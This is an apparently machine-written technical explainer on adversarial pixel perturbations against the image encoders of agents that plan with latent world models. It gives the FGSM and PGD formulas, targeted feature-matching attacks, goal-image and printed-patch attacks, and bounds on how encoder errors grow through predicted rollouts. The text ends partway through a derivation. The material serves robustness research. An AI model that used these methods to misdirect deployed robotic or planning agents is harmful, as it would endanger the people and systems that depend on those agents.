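# Adversarial attacks on the image encoders of agents that plan with latent world models

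## How agents plan with a learned model of images, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A latent world model is a set of neural networks that lets an agent predict the results of its actions without predicting whole images. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector of numbers, the latent state, which the agent uses to represent its situation. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. The agent can chain these predictions to compare several courses of action before it moves, or to practise on predicted situations during training. Researchers have used the approach for simulated robot arms, walking figures, mazes and video games.

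In an adversarial attack on the encoder, an attacker makes a small change to an image, calculated to make the encoder produce a wrong latent state. The attacker doesn't change the networks or the planning code, and a person comparing the two images may not notice a difference. Such attacks have long caused image classifiers to assign wrong labels. In a planning agent, the wrong latent state is passed to other networks and affects how the agent moves. Most of the direct experiments on these agents date from 2026 and ran in simulation.

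### From camera image to latent state

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early agent of this type, which played a car-racing game. Its vision network compressed each frame to a vector of 32 numbers, and its memory network predicted the next vector. A controller turned the image vector and the memory network's internal state into steering, acceleration and braking. The controller had 867 adjustable parameters, while the vision and memory networks together had almost 4.8 million. Over 100 trials, the agent averaged 632 points with the vision network alone and 906 with the memory network added, which was enough to count as solving the game. The controller did not receive the pixels themselves, so it could respond only to the image information that the vision network had kept.

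Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a compact recent system that later became the target of detailed attack experiments. Its encoder $E$ takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 separate values, and returns a latent state of 192 numbers. Its dynamics model $P$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a prediction:

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$$

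Here $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and the hat marks a latent state that is predicted rather than encoded. On some tasks the dynamics model receives the last three latent states instead of one.

Both networks learn together from recorded sequences of images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the encoder's latent state for the next frame. With this term alone, the encoder could make prediction trivial by returning the same vector for every image, which would be useless. A second training term therefore pushes the latent states across each batch of images towards a bell-shaped distribution.

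### Searching for actions at run time

Planning needs a goal, and in LeWorldModel the goal is a picture. In Push-T, a common test task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block about a flat arena, and the goal image shows the arrangement that the agent has to produce. The encoder converts both the current frame $o_1$ and the goal image $o_g$ into latent states. The dynamics model then runs forward from the current latent state under a candidate sequence of actions, with each prediction serving as the input to the next. Such a chain is a rollout. After $H$ steps the planner scores the sequence with a single number:

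$$C(a_1, \dots, a_H) = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{z}_1 = E(o_1), \quad z_g = E(o_g)$$

A low cost means that the rollout ends close to the encoded goal. The block's position in the arena affects the cost only through the latent state.

To find a low-cost sequence, the planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works by repeated sampling. With the settings that Maes and colleagues chose for Push-T, the planner goes through these steps:

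1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Roll each sequence out through the dynamics model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Shift the centre and spread of the distribution to match those 30, and sample again.

After 30 rounds (9,000 rollouts), the mean of the final distribution becomes the plan. CEM needs only the costs, not their gradients. It is not guaranteed to find the best sequence, and it becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

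Prediction errors build up along a rollout, so these planners execute some or all of the plan, encode a new image and plan again. This is called model-predictive control. How often they replan varies widely. LeWorldModel plans five predicted steps ahead, each covering five simulator steps, and executes all 25 simulator steps before it encodes a new frame for planning, so it plans only twice in a 50-step episode.

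*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much replanning helps. Its system uses the same cost function and also plans with CEM, but its encoder is DINOv2, a pretrained general-purpose vision network that stays frozen while the dynamics model learns. The latent state is much larger than LeWorldModel's, with one vector of 384 numbers for each of the image's 196 patches. When the agent executed a single CEM plan to the end, it succeeded in 80% of trials in a point maze and 74% in a task that requires passing through a door. With replanning, the rates rose to 98% and 96%. On Push-T the gain was smaller, from 86% to 90%. Replanning helps because each new image lets the planner start from the actual situation instead of a predicted one, so it depends on the encoder representing that image correctly.

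Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the actions by gradient descent through the dynamics model. Without replanning, this succeeded in only 22% of point-maze trials and 28% of Push-T trials, which helps explain why sampling remains the usual choice. But sampling can be slow. One DINO-WM plan, with 100 samples in each of ten rounds, took 53 seconds on a workstation graphics card. LeWorldModel, with its much smaller latent state, plans in under a second.

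Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent that also searches in latent space, but for reward instead of a match with a picture. Besides the encoder and the dynamics model it has a reward predictor $R$, a value predictor $Q$ that estimates the reward still to come, and a small policy that proposes promising actions. The planner looks for the sequence with the highest score:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

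The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The value term accounts for consequences beyond the last step of a short rollout. The search method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), samples action sequences and shifts the distribution like CEM, but uses a weighted average to do so. TD-MPC2 executes only the first action before planning again, so it plans from a new observation at every step.

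*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a broad overview of the field, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness as an open problem. Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 with image inputs on only ten tasks. In the other tasks, the encoder received a numerical description of the physical state, so pixel attacks don't apply.

### Acting from a policy trained on imagined rollouts

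Dreamer agents use rollouts for training, not for choosing actions at run time. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied the third generation, DreamerV3, to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The agent learns a world model from its own experience. It then generates imagined rollouts, which are chains of predicted latent states and rewards, and trains a policy and a value predictor on them. Both learn entirely from these rollouts, according to *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024). At run time, the policy maps the current latent state directly to an action without comparing action sequences. The newer Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, has a different architecture but still trains its agent on imagined rollouts.

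Dreamer's encoder and memory still run at every step after training and supply the policy with its input, so an altered image can still affect the action. Maes and colleagues remark that agents of this kind no longer require the world model once training ends, but this applies to the imagined rollouts and not to the encoder and memory.

The memory exists because one frame often leaves out something that matters, such as the speed at which a pole is falling. Dreamer keeps a recurrent state $h_t$, a running summary that it updates at each step. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* sets out the parts, here with $o_t$ for the image:

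$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{prior: } \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{posterior: } z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The sign ~ means that the network outputs a probability distribution and the agent draws a value from it. Suppose a robot arm has just received a command to swing left. The memory combines the previous estimate of the arm's position with that command. The network forecasts the new situation from the memory alone, and this forecast is called the prior. When the camera frame arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce a corrected estimate, called the posterior.

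*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, describes the prior as a prediction of the posterior made without access to the image. Training penalises the gap between the two distributions, which improves the prior's predictions and limits how much information from the image enters the posterior. Imagined rollouts have no images, so the agent uses the prior instead of the posterior.

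The policy receives both $h_t$ and $z_t$, so a perturbed frame affects the current action through the posterior. It also affects the next memory state, $h_{t+1}$.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoder errors matter more for agents with a dynamics model than for agents without one. In an agent that maps images straight to actions or values, the error spoils a single-step prediction, whereas a dynamics model carries it into each later step of the rollout. The experiments test natural distractions, such as new backgrounds and changed lighting, rather than attacks, but the reasoning holds whatever the source of the error. It applies most directly to LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and TD-MPC2, which compute rollouts while they act. A trained Dreamer policy computes no rollouts at run time, but the error persists through its memory.

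### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $o$ so that a network's output goes wrong while the image stays nearly the same. The usual way to enforce "nearly the same" is a limit on the largest change, which mathematicians write as the ℓ∞ norm:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

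The index $i$ runs over every colour value of every pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may alter all of them.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most harm:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(o + \delta)$$

The attacker chooses the loss $L$, which might measure the change in a policy's action or the fall in a predicted value. In an encoder attack, $L$ is computed from the latent state. An untargeted encoder attack maximises the distance between $E(o+\delta)$ and $E(o)$. A targeted one brings $E(o+\delta)$ as close as possible to a latent state chosen by the attacker, a technique known as feature matching.

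In a white-box attack the attacker has the weights of the network and can compute the gradient $g = \nabla_o L$. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. Close to the original image the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(o + \delta) \approx L(o) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Under the ℓ∞ limit, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes exactly that move, in one step:

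$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o)\big)$$

The estimated gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of all the gradient magnitudes. Changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect because there are many of them and they all push in the same direction. Random noise pushes some values up the gradient and others down it, so most of its effect cancels out. For a 224 × 224 colour image with equally steep gradients everywhere, the linear estimate makes FGSM about 670 times as effective as typical uniform noise of the same budget. Real networks are not linear, so experiments should not be expected to reproduce that ratio, but the difference makes random noise of equal or greater size a sensible control. If the noise does no harm and the calculated pattern does, the agent's weakness is not a general sensitivity to degraded images.

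One step is often too crude, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$o^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(o^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o^k)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original image. The formula is written to increase the loss, so an attacker who wants to reduce a distance, as in a targeted attack, reverses the sign. Many versions start from a random point within the budget. An untargeted encoder attack has to start away from the original image, because the gradient of the squared distance between $E(o+\delta)$ and $E(o)$ is zero there.

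Implementations differ in the number and size of the steps they take. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on four Dreamer-type agents, uses FGSM and a ten-step PGD with steps of $\epsilon/10$. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) attacks LeWorldModel with 100 steps of $\epsilon/10$ from a random start, then 20 steps of one whole colour level each, so that the result is a valid image file and rounding cannot weaken it. This attack needs gradients only from the encoder, so it avoids differentiating through the planner's random sampling, which would be awkward.

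### Where an altered image can enter

Live camera frames are the most obvious entry point. The attacker has to alter frames between the camera and the encoder, computing a new perturbation for each one. For LeWorldModel, the relevant frames are those the planner encodes when it replans. Dreamer takes in an image at every step, so the attacker has more opportunities but must compute more perturbations to attack continuously.

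Attacking the goal image takes much less effort, since the attacker can edit it once, before the episode begins. The camera frames stay clean, so the agent starts from a correct latent state but plans towards a false goal. This attack applies only to agents that are given a goal image, such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. TD-MPC2 and Dreamer, in the forms described above, maximize reward and have no goal image.

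An attacker with no access to the data stream can put something in front of the camera instead, such as a printed pattern. Such a visible patch replaces part of the scene:

$$o' = (1 - m) \odot o + m \odot p$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $p$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The attacker does not try to hide the change and limits its area instead of its strength. A physical patch also has to work from different distances and angles and under different lighting, which a digital perturbation does not. Bhosikar and colleagues altered only digital images, so their results do not show how well a printed pattern would work.

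### Why budgets from different studies do not line up

How much change a perturbation budget allows depends on the scale used for pixel values. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Bhosikar and colleagues state their budgets on this scale, and their main setting of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most four levels, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues use budgets up to 0.16. That is about 41 levels, ten times as much, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 20 levels if they run from −1 to 1, as they do in some software.

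| Attack | Image size | Largest change to one colour value | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhosikar and colleagues, main setting | 224 × 224 | 4 levels | 0.016 |
| Bhosikar and colleagues, largest setting | 224 × 224 | 16 levels | 0.063 |
| Zhang and colleagues, largest setting | 64 × 64 | about 41 levels, on a 0-to-1 scale | 0.16 |
| Visible patch | varies | up to 255 levels, inside the patch only | up to 1 |

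Converting the budgets makes results from different studies only partly comparable. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, about a twelfth as many as a 224 × 224 one, so the same $\epsilon$ gives the attacker far fewer values to adjust. The outcome measures also differ, since Bhosikar and colleagues report the share of episodes that succeed at a given budget, while Zhang and colleagues combine scores across a range of budgets into an area under a curve. A drop of 50 points in one study therefore cannot be ranked against a drop of 30 in another. Comparisons are much more reliable within a single study, where the attacked, clean and random-noise runs share the same agent and tasks.

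## How a small pixel change moves the encoder's output

### Attacking a distance instead of a label

An image classifier chooses among labels, and an attack on it succeeds once the perturbed image crosses the boundary between two of them. An encoder has no labels and no boundaries. It returns a vector, and success is a matter of how far the vector moves and where it ends up. The attacker therefore works with distances between latent states. In symbols, the untargeted objective is

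$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert E(o+\delta) - E(o) \rVert_2$$

The targeted objective, with $z^*$ for the latent state that the attacker has chosen, is

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert E(o+\delta) - z^* \rVert_2$$

The untargeted attack needs only the image and the encoder, but the attacker can't control which direction the latent moves, and it may end up somewhere no real scene would put it. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually obtains the target latent $z^*$ by encoding a second image, such as the same scene with one object moved, so the agent's other networks receive something close to an ordinary latent state. This attack is harder because it has to bring every coordinate of the latent close to a particular value.

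An attack's success also depends on how it measures the distance between the encoder's output vectors. Euclidean distance depends on both their direction and their length, while cosine distance depends only on direction. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tried both in a targeted attack on six encoders. With Euclidean distance, at least 99.98% of the attacked images received the chosen class on a ten-class test. With cosine distance, the attack worked completely on three encoders but did no better than chance on the other three. A Euclidean objective also matches the cost that LeWorldModel's planner computes.

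Cosine similarity is also high for any two images if all of an encoder's vectors share a large common component. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, therefore subtract the average vector before computing the similarity.

### Why calculated changes move the latent state further than noise

Consider a single feature that depends linearly on the image, with the value $w \cdot o$. A perturbation changes it by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, and the FGSM step makes this sum as large as the budget allows:

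$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Now suppose that each $\delta_i$ is random noise, drawn independently and uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Each value has a mean of zero and a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$. The variances add up, so the typical shift (its standard deviation) is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{3}} \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2}{\sqrt{3}}$$

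The calculated change shifts the output more than random noise does, by a factor of $\sqrt{3}\,\lVert w \rVert_1 / \lVert w \rVert_2$. If all $n$ weights have the same magnitude, this factor is $\sqrt{3n}$, which is 672 for a 224 × 224 colour image. This is the ratio given earlier in round figures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. The effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

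Real encoders depart from this estimate in several ways:

- **Unequal weights.** A feature that depends equally on 1% of the inputs gives a ratio of 67, and one that depends on a single input gives 1.7.
- **Curvature.** The weights $w$ stand for the gradient at the original image only, so the actual shift may be smaller than the linear estimate, or larger.
- **Pixel limits.** A colour value that is already 0 or 255 can move in only one direction.
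- **Whole colour levels.** Noise drawn from the whole numbers between −ε and ε has a variance of ε(ε+1)/3, with ε in levels. At a budget of one level this is twice the variance of continuous noise, and the ratio for equal weights falls from 672 to 475.

Bhosikar and colleagues compared the effects of noise and an attack on LeWorldModel. Uniform noise moved the latent state by 0.06 to 0.42 units. An untargeted PGD attack that changed each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest possible step, moved it by 6.4 units, which is 15 to 107 times as far. That is well short of 672, but it nearly reaches the lower end of the 7 to 18 units needed to make the encoder place the T-shaped block of the Push-T task somewhere else.

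### How the encoder's Jacobian limits the shift

A latent state has many coordinates, each with its own gradient. Stacking the gradients gives the Jacobian $J(o)$, a matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is the rate at which latent coordinate $j$ changes with colour value $i$. For LeWorldModel it has 192 rows and 150,528 columns. For small perturbations,

$$E(o+\delta) \approx E(o) + J(o)\,\delta$$

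The largest singular value of the Jacobian, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the most by which it can stretch any perturbation. A perturbation that changes all $n$ values by the full budget has a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so

$$\lVert J(o)\,\delta \rVert_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(J(o))\, \epsilon \sqrt{n}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has $n = 150{,}528$ pixel values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388. If each value can change by up to 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

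The inequality describes the linear approximation. To turn it into a bound on the encoder itself, one replaces the singular value at the original image with the largest one anywhere within the budget:

$$\lVert E(o+\delta) - E(o) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{n} \max_{\lVert \delta' \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sigma_{\max}(J(o+\delta'))$$

The bound holds because the straight path from $o$ to $o+\delta$ stays within the permitted set, and the total shift can't exceed what the local rates along the path allow. The bound may be far larger than any shift an attacker can achieve, since the direction of greatest stretch need not change every pixel equally. An actual attack gives a lower bound on the worst case. If PGD finds a shift of 6.4, the worst case is at least 6.4.

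The Jacobian also gives a geometric reason why random noise is weak. It has 192 rows, so to a first approximation, at most 192 independent directions in image space affect the latent state, and at least 150,336 do not. Random noise spreads evenly over all these directions, so on average no more than 0.13% of its squared length is in directions that affect the latent state. The attacker uses the gradient to concentrate the perturbation in those directions.

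The attacker's advantage over noise depends on how evenly the encoder responds across directions. In the linear approximation, the largest shift of the whole latent state is also at most 672 times the typical (root-mean-square) shift from noise. The ratio can reach 672 only if every perturbation moves the latent state along one line. If the encoder responded equally strongly in 192 directions, noise would move the latent state in all of them at once, and the maximum ratio would drop to about 48.

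Because $J(o)$ depends on the image, a pattern that works on one image may have little effect on another. Lei and colleagues tested this by using a single pattern for all images instead of a network that generates a separate perturbation for each one. Averaged across seven encoders, the share of images classified as the chosen class fell from 99.98% to 34.94% on one set of images and from 99.97% to 9.13% on another. An attacker who wants precise control over a stream of camera frames should therefore expect to compute a new perturbation as the scene changes.

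### Why a well-shaped latent distribution does not help

The bell-curve term in LeWorldModel's training depends only on how the latent states of a whole batch are spread out. It doesn't include the Jacobian at a single image, so it doesn't directly penalize sensitivity to small pixel changes.

Two encoders can have the same output distribution but differ greatly in their sensitivity to small input changes. Suppose images differ only in a quantity $u$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One encoder returns $u$. Another multiplies $u$ by 1,000 and returns the part after the decimal point, which makes it 1,000 times as sensitive to a small change in $u$. Both produce outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the same fixed rescaling would turn either set into a bell curve, so a test of the output distribution can't tell the encoders apart.

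The other part of LeWorldModel's training, the prediction error, discourages an encoder as erratic as the second one, because the dynamics model could not predict latent states that scattered with tiny movements in a scene. But the prediction error penalizes only sensitivity to the ways recorded frames differ from one another. Adversarial patterns don't occur in the recordings, so an encoder can respond strongly to them without raising its training error. An encoder that collapsed all latent states to a single vector would be the least sensitive of all, and Bhosikar and colleagues also conclude from their attacks that preventing such collapse does not provide robustness at test time.

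### From matching one image's features to attacks without task labels

The targeted objective comes from research on classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took a source image and an unrelated guide image and looked for a small change to the source that would reproduce the guide's features at a chosen layer. The objective contained no label. They attacked 100 random pairs on a standard classifier, changing each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The classifier never assigned the source's class to the altered image, and in 95% of cases it assigned the guide's class.

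Sabour and colleagues' larger test measured the features directly, using more than 20,000 pairs. With a limit of 5 levels, the attack reduced the distance to the guide's features by at least a fifth in 99.9% of pairs. They also reconstructed images from the features at different depths. The reconstructions from early layers still resembled the source, while those from later layers resembled the guide, so the change built up as it passed through the network. The altered features also behaved like those of natural images in two statistical comparisons with their neighbours.

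These networks had learned from labels, although the attack did not use any. *FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) also describes an attack on a classifier's internal features instead of its final output. Such attacks became a greater concern once developers began to reuse the same self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, in many systems. An attacker can download such an encoder and compute perturbations without knowing what a system does with the encoder's output.

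Pulfer and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on 18 vision encoders. It runs PGD for 50 steps to reduce the cosine similarity between the clean and the altered features. The budget was 8/255, and they adjusted the distortion so that each colour value typically changed by about 2.5 levels. In the main experiment, a small DINOv2 encoder stayed frozen while separate output networks learned to classify images and to divide them into labelled regions. The attack used neither of these networks.

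In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on image retrieval, where a system has to find pictures of the same building, using a smaller budget of 3/255. The table includes their result without any defence. All scores are out of 100 except the captioning score, which can exceed 100.

| Study | Encoder | Later task | Budget | Clean score | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
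| Pulfer and colleagues | DINOv2, small | Classification | 8/255 | 96.3 | 0.1 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | DINOv2, small | Segmentation | 8/255 | 81.4 | 11.6 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | CLIP | Classification from text labels | 8/255 | 55.95 | 0.03 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | SigLIP, inside PaliGemma | Captioning | 8/255 | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Belousov and colleagues | DINOv2, small | Retrieval | 3/255 | 84.46 | 0.46 |

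CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text, and PaliGemma generates text about an image. In the captioning test, the attacker never ran the much larger language network that writes the captions.

The encoders generally tolerate ordinary image distortions. The DINOv2 classifier still scored 95.8 after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5 after blurring. Like noise, these distortions alter many pixels without following the encoder's gradient. An agent that copes with poor images may still fail under a calculated perturbation that looks much milder.

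The first two rows are the most relevant to planning because they come from an attack on DINOv2's patch vectors, one for each small square of the image. DINO-WM plans with the same kind of vectors. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the single summary vector instead, classification fell to 7.9 and segmentation to 19.2, so the patch attack did more damage on both tasks. The retrieval result is also relevant because retrieval ranks images by the similarity of their features, much as a planner ranks rollouts by their distance from an encoded goal. None of these experiments ran a planner, so they can't show how often a DINO-WM agent would fail.

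A larger encoder helps only slightly. On an easy retrieval set, the attack by Pulfer and colleagues cut the score from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest DINOv2 and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) measured the features directly for eight versions of DINOv2. With a budget of 8/255, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features fell to between 0.01 and 0.12, so the two were almost at right angles. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) attacks both the final features and the attention mechanism, which controls how the network combines information from different parts of an image.

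Lei and colleagues showed that targeted attacks don't need task labels either. They trained a generator to bring the features of any image close to those of one "threat image", with a second loss term to keep the visible change small. They attacked encoders from ten self-supervised training methods and counted an attack as successful when an unseen classifier gave the altered image the same class as the threat image. The average success rate was 100% when the attacker and the classifier used the same dataset of small images, but 60.8% in the hardest combination of different datasets. Against CLIP, the averages ranged from 89% to nearly 100%. Shifting a block's position in a planner's latent state by a particular distance requires more precision, because a class covers a wide region of latent space.

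V-JEPA 2 is closer to the encoders of latent world models, since it learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a video. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked it and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, with a single optimised, visible texture. They rendered the texture onto objects in kitchen videos from which the models had to predict the next action. It made 26.1% of V-JEPA 2's previously correct predictions wrong, and 67.1% of V-JEPA 2.1's. Because any texture hides part of the scene, they also tested a random one, which made 4.7% and 5.5% wrong. The attack is only partly independent of the task, since its first stage pulls the features of different clips away from their clean values and towards a shared region, but its second stage uses the correct action labels.

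### Which latent shifts affect the agent

A long shift in latent space is harmful only if the networks that receive it respond to its direction. Let $\Delta = E(o+\delta) - E(o)$ be the shift, and let $f$ be any quantity computed from the latent state, such as a predicted value. For a small shift,

$$f(z+\Delta) - f(z) \approx \nabla f(z) \cdot \Delta$$

If $\Delta$ is at right angles to the gradient of $f$, the quantity hardly changes, at least until the shift is long enough for curvature to matter. A similar condition applies to a planner that compares rollouts with an encoded goal. Suppose that two rollouts end at $p$ and $q$, and the attack shifts the goal's latent state by $\Delta$. The difference between their squared-distance costs then changes by exactly

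$$-2\,(p - q) \cdot \Delta$$

A shift at right angles to every such difference leaves the order of the rollouts unchanged, however long it is.

A shift in a random direction has little effect on any one quantity, because in a space of 192 dimensions its typical component along a given direction is only about 7% of its length. An untargeted attack instead follows the directions in which the encoder is most sensitive. These may carry information that the agent needs, but that has to be tested by experiment.

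Pulfer and colleagues provide some evidence that, for DINOv2, disturbing the features as much as possible usually disturbs what later networks use. They compared their attack, which targets the patch vectors without task knowledge, with attacks on a particular output network. An attack designed to ruin segmentation reduced the segmentation score to 9.2 but left classification at 40.6, so it moved the features mainly in ways that mattered for segmentation. The attack on the patch vectors was nearly as effective against segmentation, reducing the score to 11.6, and it also reduced classification to 0.1.

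In other settings, the size of the change in the features is less closely tied to the drop in performance. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four chest X-ray encoders trained by latent prediction, using image corruptions and attacks that don't require the network's weights. Cosine similarity to the clean features fell as low as 0.33, but the diagnostic score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by at most 0.12. That loss would be serious in a clinic, but it is much smaller than the change in the features alone would suggest.

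A small shift in the encoder's output can also be harmful. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) removed patches from videos and compared several encoders of the same size. Under the most severe removal, the features of VideoPrism, a video encoder trained partly on text, kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to their clean values. Yet only 2.7% of the classifications based on those features were correct, compared with 46.1% for V-JEPA 2.1 on the same clips. The distinctions between actions apparently occupied a small part of VideoPrism's feature space, so losing them barely changed the overall similarity. The missing patches were ordinary damage rather than an attack, but the result means that a high similarity score doesn't prove an encoder is safe.

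Targeted attacks avoid much of this uncertainty. If $z^*$ encodes a scene in which one object has moved, the shift towards it follows a direction that the encoder uses for real movement. The harm still depends on the task. With a budget of 8/255, Bhosikar and colleagues covered 97% of the squared distance to the false goal's latent state on both Push-T and a task with a robot arm and a cube. The success rate fell from 87.0% to 21.3% on Push-T, but only from 70.0% to 53.2% on the cube task, where the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of most episodes.

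## How an encoder error travels through the predicted future

If an attack shifts the encoder's output, every rollout starts from the wrong latent state, and no new image corrects it until the agent plans again. The shift may grow, shrink or stay about the same from one predicted step to the next, and researchers disagree about which is most common.

### Comparing a clean and an attacked rollout

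Take one image, once clean and once perturbed, and roll both latent states forward under the same actions. With $k$ counting predicted steps from 0, the two rollouts are

$$\hat{z}_0 = E(o), \qquad \hat{z}_{k+1} = P(\hat{z}_k, a_k)$$

$$\hat{z}'_0 = E(o+\delta), \qquad \hat{z}'_{k+1} = P(\hat{z}'_k, a_k)$$

The gap between the two predictions after $k$ steps is $d_k = \lVert \hat{z}'_k - \hat{z}_k \rVert$. Both predictions have to use the same actions, because otherwise part of the gap would come from the actions rather than the encoder.

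Now suppose that one step of the dynamics model never multiplies the distance between two latent states by more than $L$, whatever the states and the action:

$$\lVert P(z', a) - P(z, a) \rVert \le L\, \lVert z' - z \rVert$$

The smallest $L$ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics model. The first step gives $d_1 \le L\,d_0$, the second gives $d_2 \le L\,d_1 \le L^2 d_0$, and after $k$ steps

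$$d_k \le L^k d_0$$

The table applies this to an encoder error of 0.1. The values of $L$ are illustrations, not measurements of a particular network.

| Predicted step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap, L = 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Largest possible gap, L = 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Largest possible gap, L = 1.2 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.173 | 0.207 | 0.249 |

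*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) sets out the theory behind this bound. It shows that the constants multiply when one function feeds into another. It extends the result to models that predict probabilities by using the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

Their example of a grid with obstacles shows how $L$ can exceed 1 even when nothing is wrong with the model. If two agents on neighbouring squares both try to move up, a wall may stop only one of them. The distance between them, counted in squares, then doubles from 1 to 2, so $L$ is 2.

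### Why the actual gap can be much smaller than the bound

The Lipschitz constant $L$ describes the worst pair of states and the worst action, so the error from a particular attack may grow more slowly than $L$ allows. For example, a dynamics model with two latent coordinates might double the first and halve the second at each step. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, so an initial gap of 0.1 can grow to at most 3.2 after five steps. A gap of 0.1 along the first coordinate reaches 3.2, but a gap of the same size along the second shrinks to 0.003.

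For small gaps in a real network, the corresponding statement is

$$\hat{z}'_k - \hat{z}_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, (\hat{z}'_0 - \hat{z}_0)$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the dynamics model at step $i$ of the clean rollout. The direction that one step stretches most need not be the direction that the next step stretches, so the product can be far smaller than $L^k$. An attacker who maximises only the encoder's shift leaves this to chance. To exploit the dynamics model as well, the attacker would have to maximise $d_k$ instead of $d_0$, which takes gradients through the rollout and a guess at the actions the agent will consider.

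How much the gap can grow also depends on rollout length. At $L = 1.2$ it can grow by a factor of at most 1.7 over three steps, 2.5 over five and 15 over fifteen. TD-MPC2 usually plans three steps ahead and LeWorldModel five, so the gap has little time to grow exponentially before the agent replans. But the one-level attack on LeWorldModel described earlier starts with an error that is close to a meaningful displacement of the block even without amplification.

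### Ordinary prediction error is a separate quantity

Rollouts drift away from reality without any attack, because the dynamics model makes a small mistake at each step. Let $e$ be the largest such one-step mistake when the model starts from the encoding of a real, clean frame. The distance between the attacked rollout and the latent states that the encoder would report for the true future is then at most

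$$L^k d_0 + e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

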